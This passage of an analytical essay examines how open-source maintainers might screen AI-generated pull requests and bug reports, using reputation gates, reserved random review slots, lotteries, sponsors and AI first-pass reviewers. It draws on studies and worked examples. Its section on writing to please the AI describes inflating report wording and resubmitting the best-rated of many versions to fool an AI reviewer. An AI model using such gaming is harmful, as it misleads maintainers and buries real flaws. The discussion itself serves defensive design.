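People could still use ordinary names, but nobody would trust anyone who did, so honest players would choose permanent names. Players could then cooperate with newcomers from the start, and the only losses would come from mistakes.

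Reviewers would gain less than this, because Friedman and Resnick assume all players are equally able and reputation only motivates them to behave. A maintainer also wants to know whether a stranger is competent. Suppose unknown senders submit 100 reports, of which 5 are valid, and 60 of the other 95 come from people the project has already banned under other names. Permanent identities would remove those 60 and raise the valid share from 5% to 12.5%, but a busy maintainer might still read known senders first.

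Permanent identities also make a reviewer's mistake more harmful. In the game, punishment lasts one round, but if a project bans people for good, a newcomer banned by mistake could never return.

### Merge rates for one-time contributors

Merge rates in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* show that outsiders' chances of getting code accepted worsened in 2025. The study defines a one-time contributor as anyone who sent exactly one pull request or issue to a given project.

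The researchers based their forecast on combined weekly figures from the 294 projects, giving more weight to busier ones. They used a statistical model to estimate the usual level and variation of the merge rate and project them into 2025. The actual rate for one-time contributors was 9 percentage points below the forecast, which implies that maintainers merged about 40% of their pull requests, compared with a forecast of about half.

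The last row of the table combines the study's figures for volume and merge rate.

| Compared with the forecast for 2025 | One-time contributors | Recurring contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests sent | +5.84% | +6.91% |
| Additional pull requests a week, all projects | 25 | 497 |
| Merge rate | −18.18% | −3.45% |
| Pull requests merged (calculated) | about −13% | about +3% |

One-time contributors therefore sent more work than expected and got less of it accepted. Their work may have gotten worse, or maintainers may have become more suspicious of it. Suppose 50 of every 100 pull requests from one-time contributors used to be good, and maintainers merged those 50. If AI slop cut the number of good ones to 41, fair-minded maintainers would merge 41. They would also merge 41 if 50 were still good but they had grown suspicious and closed 9 of those unread. Someone would have to review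 the rejected pull requests to tell these cases apart.

The researchers also had no comparison group of projects untouched by AI, so the gap includes the effects of anything else that changed in 2025. But when they repeated the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024, they found no false effect for pull requests. Which group a contributor falls into also depends partly on the outcome, since newcomers whose first change gets merged are probably more likely to return and count as recurring.

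Refusing every pull request from one-time contributors would not have fully offset the year's unexpected growth. These contributors sent 5% or 6% of all pull requests, and about 95% of the additional pull requests came from recurring contributors. But "recurring" includes anyone who came back even once, including people who sent slop twice, so a gate that required a longer record would have stopped more.

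### Pull requests closed as slop

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular, mature projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as slop. They found 1,786 up to the end of July 2026, from 1,074 people in just 76 projects. The real number is probably higher, because other projects may close slop without calling it that.

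Only 11 of these pull requests were merged. Half of the rest were closed within about six and a half hours, though the average time to close was 3.25 days. The speed alone doesn't show that maintainers were careless. Raskin and colleagues compare these results with a study of 291 projects from before AI coding tools, in which maintainers also typically dealt with a pull request within a day but merged about 85%.

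The reasons are more informative. Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for running AI models, supplied 454 of the cases, and Click, a toolkit for command-line programs, supplied 291. Together, these two projects account for 42% of the cases, and the table shows how much they affect the results. A pull request can have more than one reason.

| Reason given by the maintainer or a bot | All projects | Without Transformers and Click |
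|---|---|---|
| None | 439 (25%) | 100 (10%) |
| It looked AI-generated | 171 (10%) | 133 (13%) |
| The author's profile | 94 (5%) | 68 (7%) |

Raskin and colleagues write that most closures came without a reason, but by their own count about a quarter did. Over three-quarters of these happened at the two largest projects, so closing without a reason may be a habit of those projects more than a general practice.

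Explicit judgements about the sender were less common. They included closing pull requests from new accounts that had opened several in a short time. A bot at Transformers flags new accounts and accounts that have copied an unusual number of projects within a day. Maintainers there also rejected a change because the project does not allow AI-generated code in a first contribution.

Authors protested in 4.1% of cases, which Raskin and colleagues take as some reassurance that maintainers were not mislabelling honest work. This is weak evidence, because a newcomer may find it easier to leave than to argue with a stranger who has just called their work slop. The researchers acknowledge that maintainers may have mistaken beginners' weak code for AI output. A beginner whose code is mislabelled without explanation doesn't learn what to fix.

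### Where future maintainers come from

Open-source projects recruit most of their maintainers from people who began as outsiders. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* describes the usual path, in which someone uses the software, reports problems, sends patches and eventually joins the core team. Because this takes years, a project that shuts out newcomers can look healthy long after it has stopped recruiting, which the researchers call a "rigidity trap".

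A hypothetical project has ten maintainers, and a fifth of them leave each year. Every year 100 newcomers get a first change merged, and two of them become maintainers three years later, which keeps the team at ten. The project then introduces a gate that halves the number of newcomers who get a first change merged.

| Years after the gate | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
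| Average number of maintainers | 10 | 9 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 5 |

For three years the gate saves reviewing time and seems to do no harm. After that, the project has fewer reviewers, which gives those who remain a reason to tighten the gate.

The outcome depends on which newcomers the gate turns away. If it stops only people who would have sent one patch and disappeared, the team stays at ten. Vouch may do fairly well here, because people who hope to stay have more reason to write an introduction than people who plan to send a single patch. A minimum account age does worse, since it also excludes keen beginners who have just joined GitHub.

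Having no reputation gate can also harm recruitment. Mentors quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* complain that people using AI are "monopolizing the simplest" of the tasks set aside for beginners. A beginner may give up after finding every easy task taken, or after waiting months for a review because the queue is full of slop.

AI might also let five maintainers do the work of ten, but relying on that would be risky because AI has so far sped up writing more than reviewing. No published study appears to compare how many new maintainers join projects with and without a gate, and most gates are too recent for the loss in the example to have shown up.

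### What happened to email

Email providers have judged senders by reputation for about twenty years, long enough for the side effects to appear. Taylor (2006), in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service*, explained how Gmail rated the domains that sent it mail, using technical checks that a message really came from the domain it named. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, in *The War Against Spam*, outline how the system worked a little later:

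1. Gmail counts the spam and the wanted mail from each source, such as a domain or a server's numerical address.
2. Automatic filters decide which is which, and users correct them by clicking "Report Spam" or "Not Spam".
3. Software turns the counts into a reputation score, which can change quickly.
4. Mail from a source with a very low score goes straight to the spam folder. For other mail, the score is one of several things the filters consider.

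A new mail server has no record for providers to judge. According to Word to the Wise, a consultancy that advises on email delivery, some providers slow down an unfamiliar sender's mail while they work out whether the sender is genuine. Others put some of it in the bulk folder and watch whether recipients retrieve it. Newcomers can therefore build a record even while the provider distrusts them, which they can't do at a project that closes pull requests unread.

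Taylor and colleagues call the fight against spam a success, with the overwhelming majority of it caught. As evidence that Gmail rarely marked wanted mail as spam, they note that users seldom felt the need to check their spam folders. But they also say that many users hardly ever looked there, and those users would not have known what they were missing. The paper gives no totals, and it cannot separate the effect of reputation from that of filters that read the messages. Spammers also adapted by opening thousands of accounts at free services with good reputations and getting people to solve the puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups.

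In 2007 several internet providers planned to charge businesses for guaranteed email delivery. *Email blackmail is unnecessary* (Buchheit, 2007) argued in response that a good reputation system could deliver legitimate bulk mail "without punishing non-profits, mailing lists, startups", or anyone else who couldn't afford the fee.

Some people who run their own mail servers believe the opposite happened. Fenollosa declared in 2022 that the era of independent servers was over because large providers block almost everyone except one another. In Fenollosa's account, a business that wants its mail to arrive now has to pay an approved company to send it.

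In an August 2026 discussion on Hacker News, a technology forum, one person reported hosting their own email for about 35 years with hardly any problems. Another had set up all the recommended authentication and had never sent bulk mail, but still had constant difficulty reaching Gmail and Outlook users. Several commenters thought the difference was luck, because a rented server comes with an IP address whose previous user may have sent spam. One person who moved to a new server without difficulty had kept the same domains, which may have helped. If old domains keep their reputation when they move, people who started early have an advantage that newcomers cannot buy. But these are anecdotes from people who chose to comment.

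The email hosting market has become more concentrated. UC San Diego's *Who's Got Your Mail?* reports that Google's and Microsoft's shares had grown by 2.3% and 2.9% since June 2017. Of the domains that stopped hosting their own email, more than a quarter moved to one of those two companies. Reputation scores may have contributed, but many organisations would have switched anyway to avoid the work of running a server.

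The requirements have also become stricter. APNIC's *Email is getting harder to self-host. Or is it?* (2024) noted that Google, Yahoo and Microsoft were planning to enforce tougher authentication standards. Providers also told senders to keep spam complaints below 0.3%, according to Word to the Wise's *Gmail says your unsubscribe "Needs work"*. A company that emails a million people can get almost 3,000 complaints and stay below that limit. For a club that emails 200, a single complaint is 0.5%, so a provider that applied the limit strictly to each mailing would penalise the club for it.

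### Famous names in peer review

A known name can also change how reviewers judge a submission after reading it. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper by two of the study's own authors: Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. Different versions of the manuscript named only Smith, only Inoua or nobody. The table covers reviewers whose invitation named no author, so the name could not have influenced their decision to take part.

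| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

The content was identical, so the name made the difference. The experiment doesn't show which group judged the paper correctly, and it used only one paper and one unusually famous author. Naming Inoua in the invitation turned out to be an unplanned partial remedy. Reviewers who saw the name there and still agreed to review the paper were milder, and among them the paper's disadvantage compared with the anonymous version was no longer statistically significant.

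Differences this large would distort a track record. If Smith and Inoua each submitted ten equally good papers, and single reviewers recommended rejection at the same rates, about eight of Smith's papers would avoid a recommendation to reject, but only three or four of Inoua's would. A gate that required success in at least half of earlier submissions would admit Smith and refuse Inoua. The effect is probably weaker for security reports, because whether an exploit works doesn't depend on who submitted it.

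*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes a broader test at a computer science conference. Each paper had four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and institutions and two who could not. Seeing this information multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company. A paper with a 30% chance of a positive review from a reviewer who couldn't see the names would have a 41%, 40% or 47% chance, respectively, from one who could.

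The conference also let reviewers say which papers they wanted to read, a choice much like the one made at a reputation gate. Reviewers who could see authors' names asked for 22% fewer papers than those who could not, and favoured papers from top institutions. This makes the two groups' scores harder to compare, because they may have received papers for different reasons.

Other studies make the harm to newcomers look less certain. Tomkins and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rebecca Blank, with 1,498 economics papers, in which authors from middle-ranking institutions and from outside academia did better when reviewers knew who they were. According to UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025), a 2025 field study led by Tim Pleskac found that early-career applicants to a conference scored slightly worse under anonymous review, and that disagreement between reviewers mattered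 far more than whether they saw names. However, *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, which covers 71 computer science conferences, found that newcomers to a conference were under-represented where reviewers could see names.

Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that hiding names did not raise the ratings of the lowest-ranked third of research groups, perhaps because reviewers already treated those groups as more or less anonymous. If so, unknown authors would lose mainly because famous ones are rated higher for their names. That still hurts unknown authors when places are limited, as they are whenever reviewers cannot read every submission.

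### AI also helps newcomers

One could argue that entrenchment is less of a worry because AI has made it easier for outsiders to contribute. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* cites a controlled study in which AI raised productivity most among less experienced developers. Kusumegi and colleagues found that preprint authors who probably write in English as a second language increased their output especially sharply once they used AI.

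But established people use AI too. In 2025, recurring contributors to the 294 projects increased their output slightly more than one-time contributors did, so AI had not yet shifted the balance towards outsiders there.

AI may also raise the dues for newcomers. In Friedman and Resnick's game, the dues must take at least as much effort as a cheat stands to gain. Suppose abusing a good record brings in 6, and each accepted patch takes effort worth 2 to write by hand. Requiring three accepted patches is then enough to deter a cheat from starting again. If AI cuts the effort to 0.5 per patch, a project would have to require twelve. A newcomer who uses AI would still put in effort worth 6, but one who writes by hand would put in 24. Maintainers would have to review four times as many patches before they could trust anyone.

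The most encouraging case is curl, whose maintainers kept reading changes from people they had never heard of. Newcomers contributed a great deal to the project in 2026, many of them probably with help from AI.

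## Designs that keep a way in for unknown senders

A middle position is to let reputation decide the order of the queue without excluding anyone. In the running example, however, the 40 weekly reports from known senders (30% valid) take up all the maintainers' time, so no one reads the 160 from unknown senders (2.5% valid) unless the project takes a further step to include them.

### Reserved slots

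The maintainers could set aside 4 of their 40 weekly reviews for reports drawn at random from unknown senders. On average, they would find 10.8 real flaws in the other 36 reviews and 0.1 in the reserved four, which would lower the weekly total from 12 to 10.9.

In return, the maintainers learn roughly how many of the reports they have been ignoring are valid. After ten weeks they have read 40 reports from strangers. About one would be valid if the base rate is still 2.5%, and about six if it has risen to 15%. Suppose they agree to reconsider the gate if they find four or more valid reports.

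| Valid share of unknown senders' reports | Valid reports expected among 40 | Chance of finding four or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1 | 2% |
| 7.5% | 3 | 35% |
| 15% | 6 | 87% |

This rule rarely raises a false alarm and usually detects a large change. It is less reliable at 7.5%, beyond which the gate discards most of the real flaws, so the maintainers might need more than ten weeks to notice.

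Reserving one slot a week instead of four would lose less than 0.3 findings a week, but collecting the same sample would take 40 weeks. The valid share of submissions to curl at least tripled between January and late April 2026, so a 40-week sample would have been too slow to show the change as it happened.

Finding six valid reports would tell the maintainers that the gate was discarding about 24 of 36 real flaws a week, which is a good reason to add an evidence check or look for more reviewers. It would not be a reason to start reading at random, because a known sender's report would still be twice as likely to be valid as a stranger's.

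The draw has to be random, because if the maintainers picked the most promising-looking reports from strangers, they might find more flaws but would learn little about the other reports. The slots do little for any one newcomer, whose report has a 4 in 160 chance of being read.

### Exploration in hiring

Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the slot machines called one-armed bandits. A gambler can keep playing the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) or try others to learn whether they pay more (exploration). A gambler who only exploits may never find a better machine.

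Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, applied this idea to a large American company's job applications. The company received nearly 40,000 in 2018 and 2019, for posts in fields such as consulting and data science, and its recruiters interviewed about 6% of the applicants. The researchers used the results of earlier interviews to train two models. One picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty:

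score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction.

Applicants who differed most from those the model had already learned about got the largest bonus. Each model chose as many people as the recruiters had.

| Who chose the interviewees | Estimated share the company would hire | Share who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Model without exploration | 32% | 4.2% |
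| Model with exploration | 27% | 24.3% |

Exploration lowered the hiring rate by five percentage points, but the exploring model still did far better than the recruiters. A third version had to select from each group in proportion to its share of applicants, and its hiring rate was only about 10%. Li and colleagues think this quota forced the model to pick too many minority applicants when they were weak and too few when they were strong. Four fixed slots a week are similarly rigid, so a project might add slots when strangers' reports prove valid and remove some when they don't.

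The researchers also simulated a steady improvement in one group of applicants. Both models eventually detected it, but the exploring model did so much sooner. When they simulated a decline instead, the exploring model selected far fewer applicants from that group.

The company never used either model. It had outcomes only for people it had interviewed, so Li and colleagues had to estimate the rest from similar applicants. Neither model visibly learned anything over the period in the real data, so the evidence for faster learning comes from the simulations. People who send bug reports can also game an uncertainty bonus more easily than job applicants can, by making a new account look unusual. A random draw is cruder but harder to manipulate, as long as one person can't enter it under many names.

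### Partial lotteries

Several research funders choose proposals partly by lottery. Most of them have reviewers discard the weak proposals and then draw lots among the rest. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation among the funders that have done this, and points out that a proposal can lose to a clearly weaker one.

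The Volkswagen Foundation used both methods in a programme for risky ideas that ran from 2013 to about 2021. A jury that could not see applicants' names chose some projects, and the foundation drew others at random from those the jury considered good enough. According to DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*, the two groups had very similar publications, patents and career effects. The draw also brought in more early-career researchers.

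That result suggests that experts could not rank the good proposals better than chance, but a larger study of conference papers suggests that they can. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) took 10,625 papers rejected by a leading machine learning conference and asked which of them a more generous conference should have accepted. Those with the highest average review scores later attracted more citations than a random selection. Wang's random selection included weak papers, whereas the foundation's jury had already removed weak proposals. A draw therefore seems most defensible among submissions that reviewers have already found hard to separate.

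Drawing lots that late saves little reviewing, because somebody has to assess every proposal first. A German foundation that supports innovation in university teaching held its draw before review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, describe the 2024 round:

1. Applicants sent an outline of at most 1,500 characters, and 5,792 were eligible.
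2. The foundation drew 500 and invited those applicants to write full proposals.
3. Reviewers assessed the 461 that arrived, and the foundation funded 152.

The researchers estimate that the process took €4.19 million worth of people's time, compared with €13.13 million if everyone who wanted to had sent a full proposal. Women received 47% of the grants, up from 38% in 2022, when the foundation considered applications in order of arrival. The evidence for that increase is fairly weak because it comes from small numbers and a single earlier year.

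The savings may not carry over to a flood of AI-written submissions. Applicants and their collaborators spent about 72 hours on each full proposal, while a reviewer needed less than two, so most of the saving came from proposals that nobody had to write. AI already reduces the effort of writing them. The draw would still reduce reviewers' work, but it discarded more than 90% of the outlines regardless of merit.

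Lotteries may also attract more applicants. Applications for the British Academy's small grants rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100 after it introduced a draw in 2022, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). AI and other causes may explain part of this rise, but applications for the academy's postdoctoral fellowships rose by only 14% between 2022 and 2025, according to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*. If AI can complete an entry in a few seconds, anyone can improve their odds by entering repeatedly, so a lottery also needs a limit on entries per person.

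Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who compiled the fellowship figures, recommend almost the opposite of a lottery. In advice quoted in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, they suggest shifting attention towards the lead researcher, the team and their previous work. Applications to the 12 funders they surveyed rose 57% in three years, and they expect AI agents to make written proposals a poor basis for choosing. They acknowledge that their approach risks concentrating money on people who have already succeeded.

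### Limits that loosen and sponsors who answer for newcomers

A project could allow a newcomer one open pull request, then two after the first merge and five after the third. A low starting limit would hardly affect most honest newcomers. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Pinto and colleagues, from before AI coding agents, in which casual contributors were 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.7% of the commits (recorded changes). The main weakness is that AI can earn a higher limit by correcting typos, unless maintainers count only changes that took some skill.

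No published trial appears to have tested limits of this kind. GitHub could run one by switching the limits on for a random half of the projects that want them. If the limits work, maintainers should spend fewer hours on each change they merge, and as many first-time contributors as before should come back with a second change. The number who come back matters because rejection discourages people. In a survey by Steinmacher and colleagues, also cited by Rahman's team, about 30% of contributors whose pull requests had failed said the experience put them off.

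A sponsor is an established contributor who checks a newcomer's work and loses some standing if it turns out to be bad. This spreads the checking among more people without reducing the total. Whether it works depends on the size of the penalty. With no penalty, a sponsor has no reason to refuse a friend. If sponsors gain one point of standing for a good newcomer and lose five for a bad one, they will back only people with at least a 5/6 (about 83%) chance of being good, which few strangers could show.

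Reserved slots would allow a test of sponsors. If 20% of sponsored strangers' reports were valid, compared with 2.5% of those drawn at random, sponsors would clearly be adding information. The random draw would also include some valid reports from people who had tried and failed to find a sponsor. If there were many, sponsors would probably be backing people they already knew.

In research funding, a "golden ticket" lets one reviewer push through a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Some indirect evidence comes from Wang, who found that rejected conference papers with one unusually keen reviewer did about as well as papers picked at random. With the conference's intake increased by 10%, papers chosen by average score ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than those with a lone supporter. But Wang inferred support from review scores, and a sponsor with something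 to lose might choose more carefully.

### AI as the first reviewer

An AI system could read every submission and pass the best ones to people, so that no stranger's work went unread. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) cites a survey in which 53% of peer reviewers said they already used AI informally.

In code review, AI mostly adds comments and leaves the decision to people. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests written by coding agents. Projects merged 45% of those that only AI had commented on and 68% of those that only people had commented on. The AI reviews may not have caused the difference, since maintainers may not comment on changes they don't want. However, many of the AI comments were unhelpful. In 60% of the 98 rejected pull requests that only AI had reviewed, at most about 30%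 of the comments raised a substantive problem. The researchers identified such comments partly by keywords, which can miss useful advice that is worded differently.

For security reports, a first reviewer has to recognise which ones are urgent. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) cites a test by Jafarikhah and colleagues on more than 31,000 known flaws, in which GPT-5 got about 79% of the parts of a standard severity rating right. The rating has eight basic parts, so if the errors were independent, all eight would be right only about 15% of the time. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) tested models on how urgently an organisation should respond to various flaws. Only Gemini was right more often than wrong, and most of the errors exaggerated the urgency. Both tests used models that are now at least a year old, and today's would probably do better.

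The AI review system in the AAAI conference's pilot also struggled to judge importance. Biswas and colleagues report that its reviews were more likely than human ones to overemphasise minor issues, and that respondents complained that it had trouble telling which problems mattered most. The system was much better than a simple AI reviewer at finding planted errors. But it gave no scores, so the pilot doesn't show how well it would have chosen papers for people to read.

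Accuracy in a test can also mislead when the test contains too many good submissions. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) collected 9,942 publicly disclosed reports from HackerOne, and 86% of them were valid. Suppose an AI reviewer passes 90% of valid reports and 25% of invalid ones. In that collection, 96% of the reports it passed would be valid. In the running example, where only 8% of submissions are valid, 24% of those it passed would be valid.

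### Writing to please the AI

Senders can adapt their wording to an AI reviewer. *Narratives Mislead* explains that bug bounty reports use dramatic phrases such as "could lead to remote code execution", and finds that models make systematic errors when rating them. Random errors would only make the order of the queue less accurate, whereas consistent overrating would move the wrong reports to the top.

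A sender can also generate several versions of a report and submit the one that their own copy of the AI reviewer rates highest. Suppose each version of an invalid report has an independent 10% chance of passing. With two versions, the chance that at least one passes is 19%, and with ten it is 65%. In the original running example, a check that passes more than about 18% of invalid reports finds fewer flaws than the reputation gate, so two versions would cancel the AI reviewer's advantage. Real verdicts on different versions would be more alike, so the rate would rise more slowly. An evidence check is much less vulnerable, because rewording a report doesn't make a broken exploit work.

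### Whether a person still oversees anything

People already leave much of the review of AI-written code to AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written and human-written pull requests in the same projects. People were less likely to comment directly on the AI-written ones. When they did take part, they often gave instructions to an agent instead of assessing the code themselves.

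Oversight varies with how people use AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined merged pull requests in open-source AI research projects. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of those without signs of AI. The review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, though this gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor had submitted. For people running fleets of agents, the review rate was below 30%.

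If an AI reviewer decides which reports the maintainers see, they can correct its mistaken approvals but never learn of its mistaken rejections. They could use their reserved slots to read a random sample of the rejected reports. Suppose 15% of strangers' reports are valid, and the AI reviewer rejects 90% of the invalid ones. If it also rejects 10% of the valid ones, a sample of 40 rejections would contain about one valid report on average. If it rejects 50% of the valid ones, the sample would contain between three and four.

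### More people to review

A project can also use paid triage, which means paying people to read the reports its maintainers cannot. At four hours per report, the 160 reports from unknown senders would take 640 hours a week, or 16 full-time reviewers. If 2.5% of the reports were valid, finding each real flaw would take 160 hours of paid work, compared with about 27 hours if 15% were valid.

Few volunteer projects could afford this. Two full-time triagers could give each report half an hour and pass on the plausible ones, but they would be more likely to dismiss a subtle flaw, especially if they didn't know the software well. There appear to be no published figures on how often paid triagers reject valid reports. Maintainers would still have to fix whatever the triagers found.

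Handling minor reports in public, as curl has done since October, brings in unpaid help, although Stenberg accepts that each report takes as much work as before. In recent years, the team could quickly tell that over 90% of submissions were below HIGH severity, so most reports can be handled this way. Public handling could also let newcomers become known without submitting a report, because maintainers can see how they assess someone else's.
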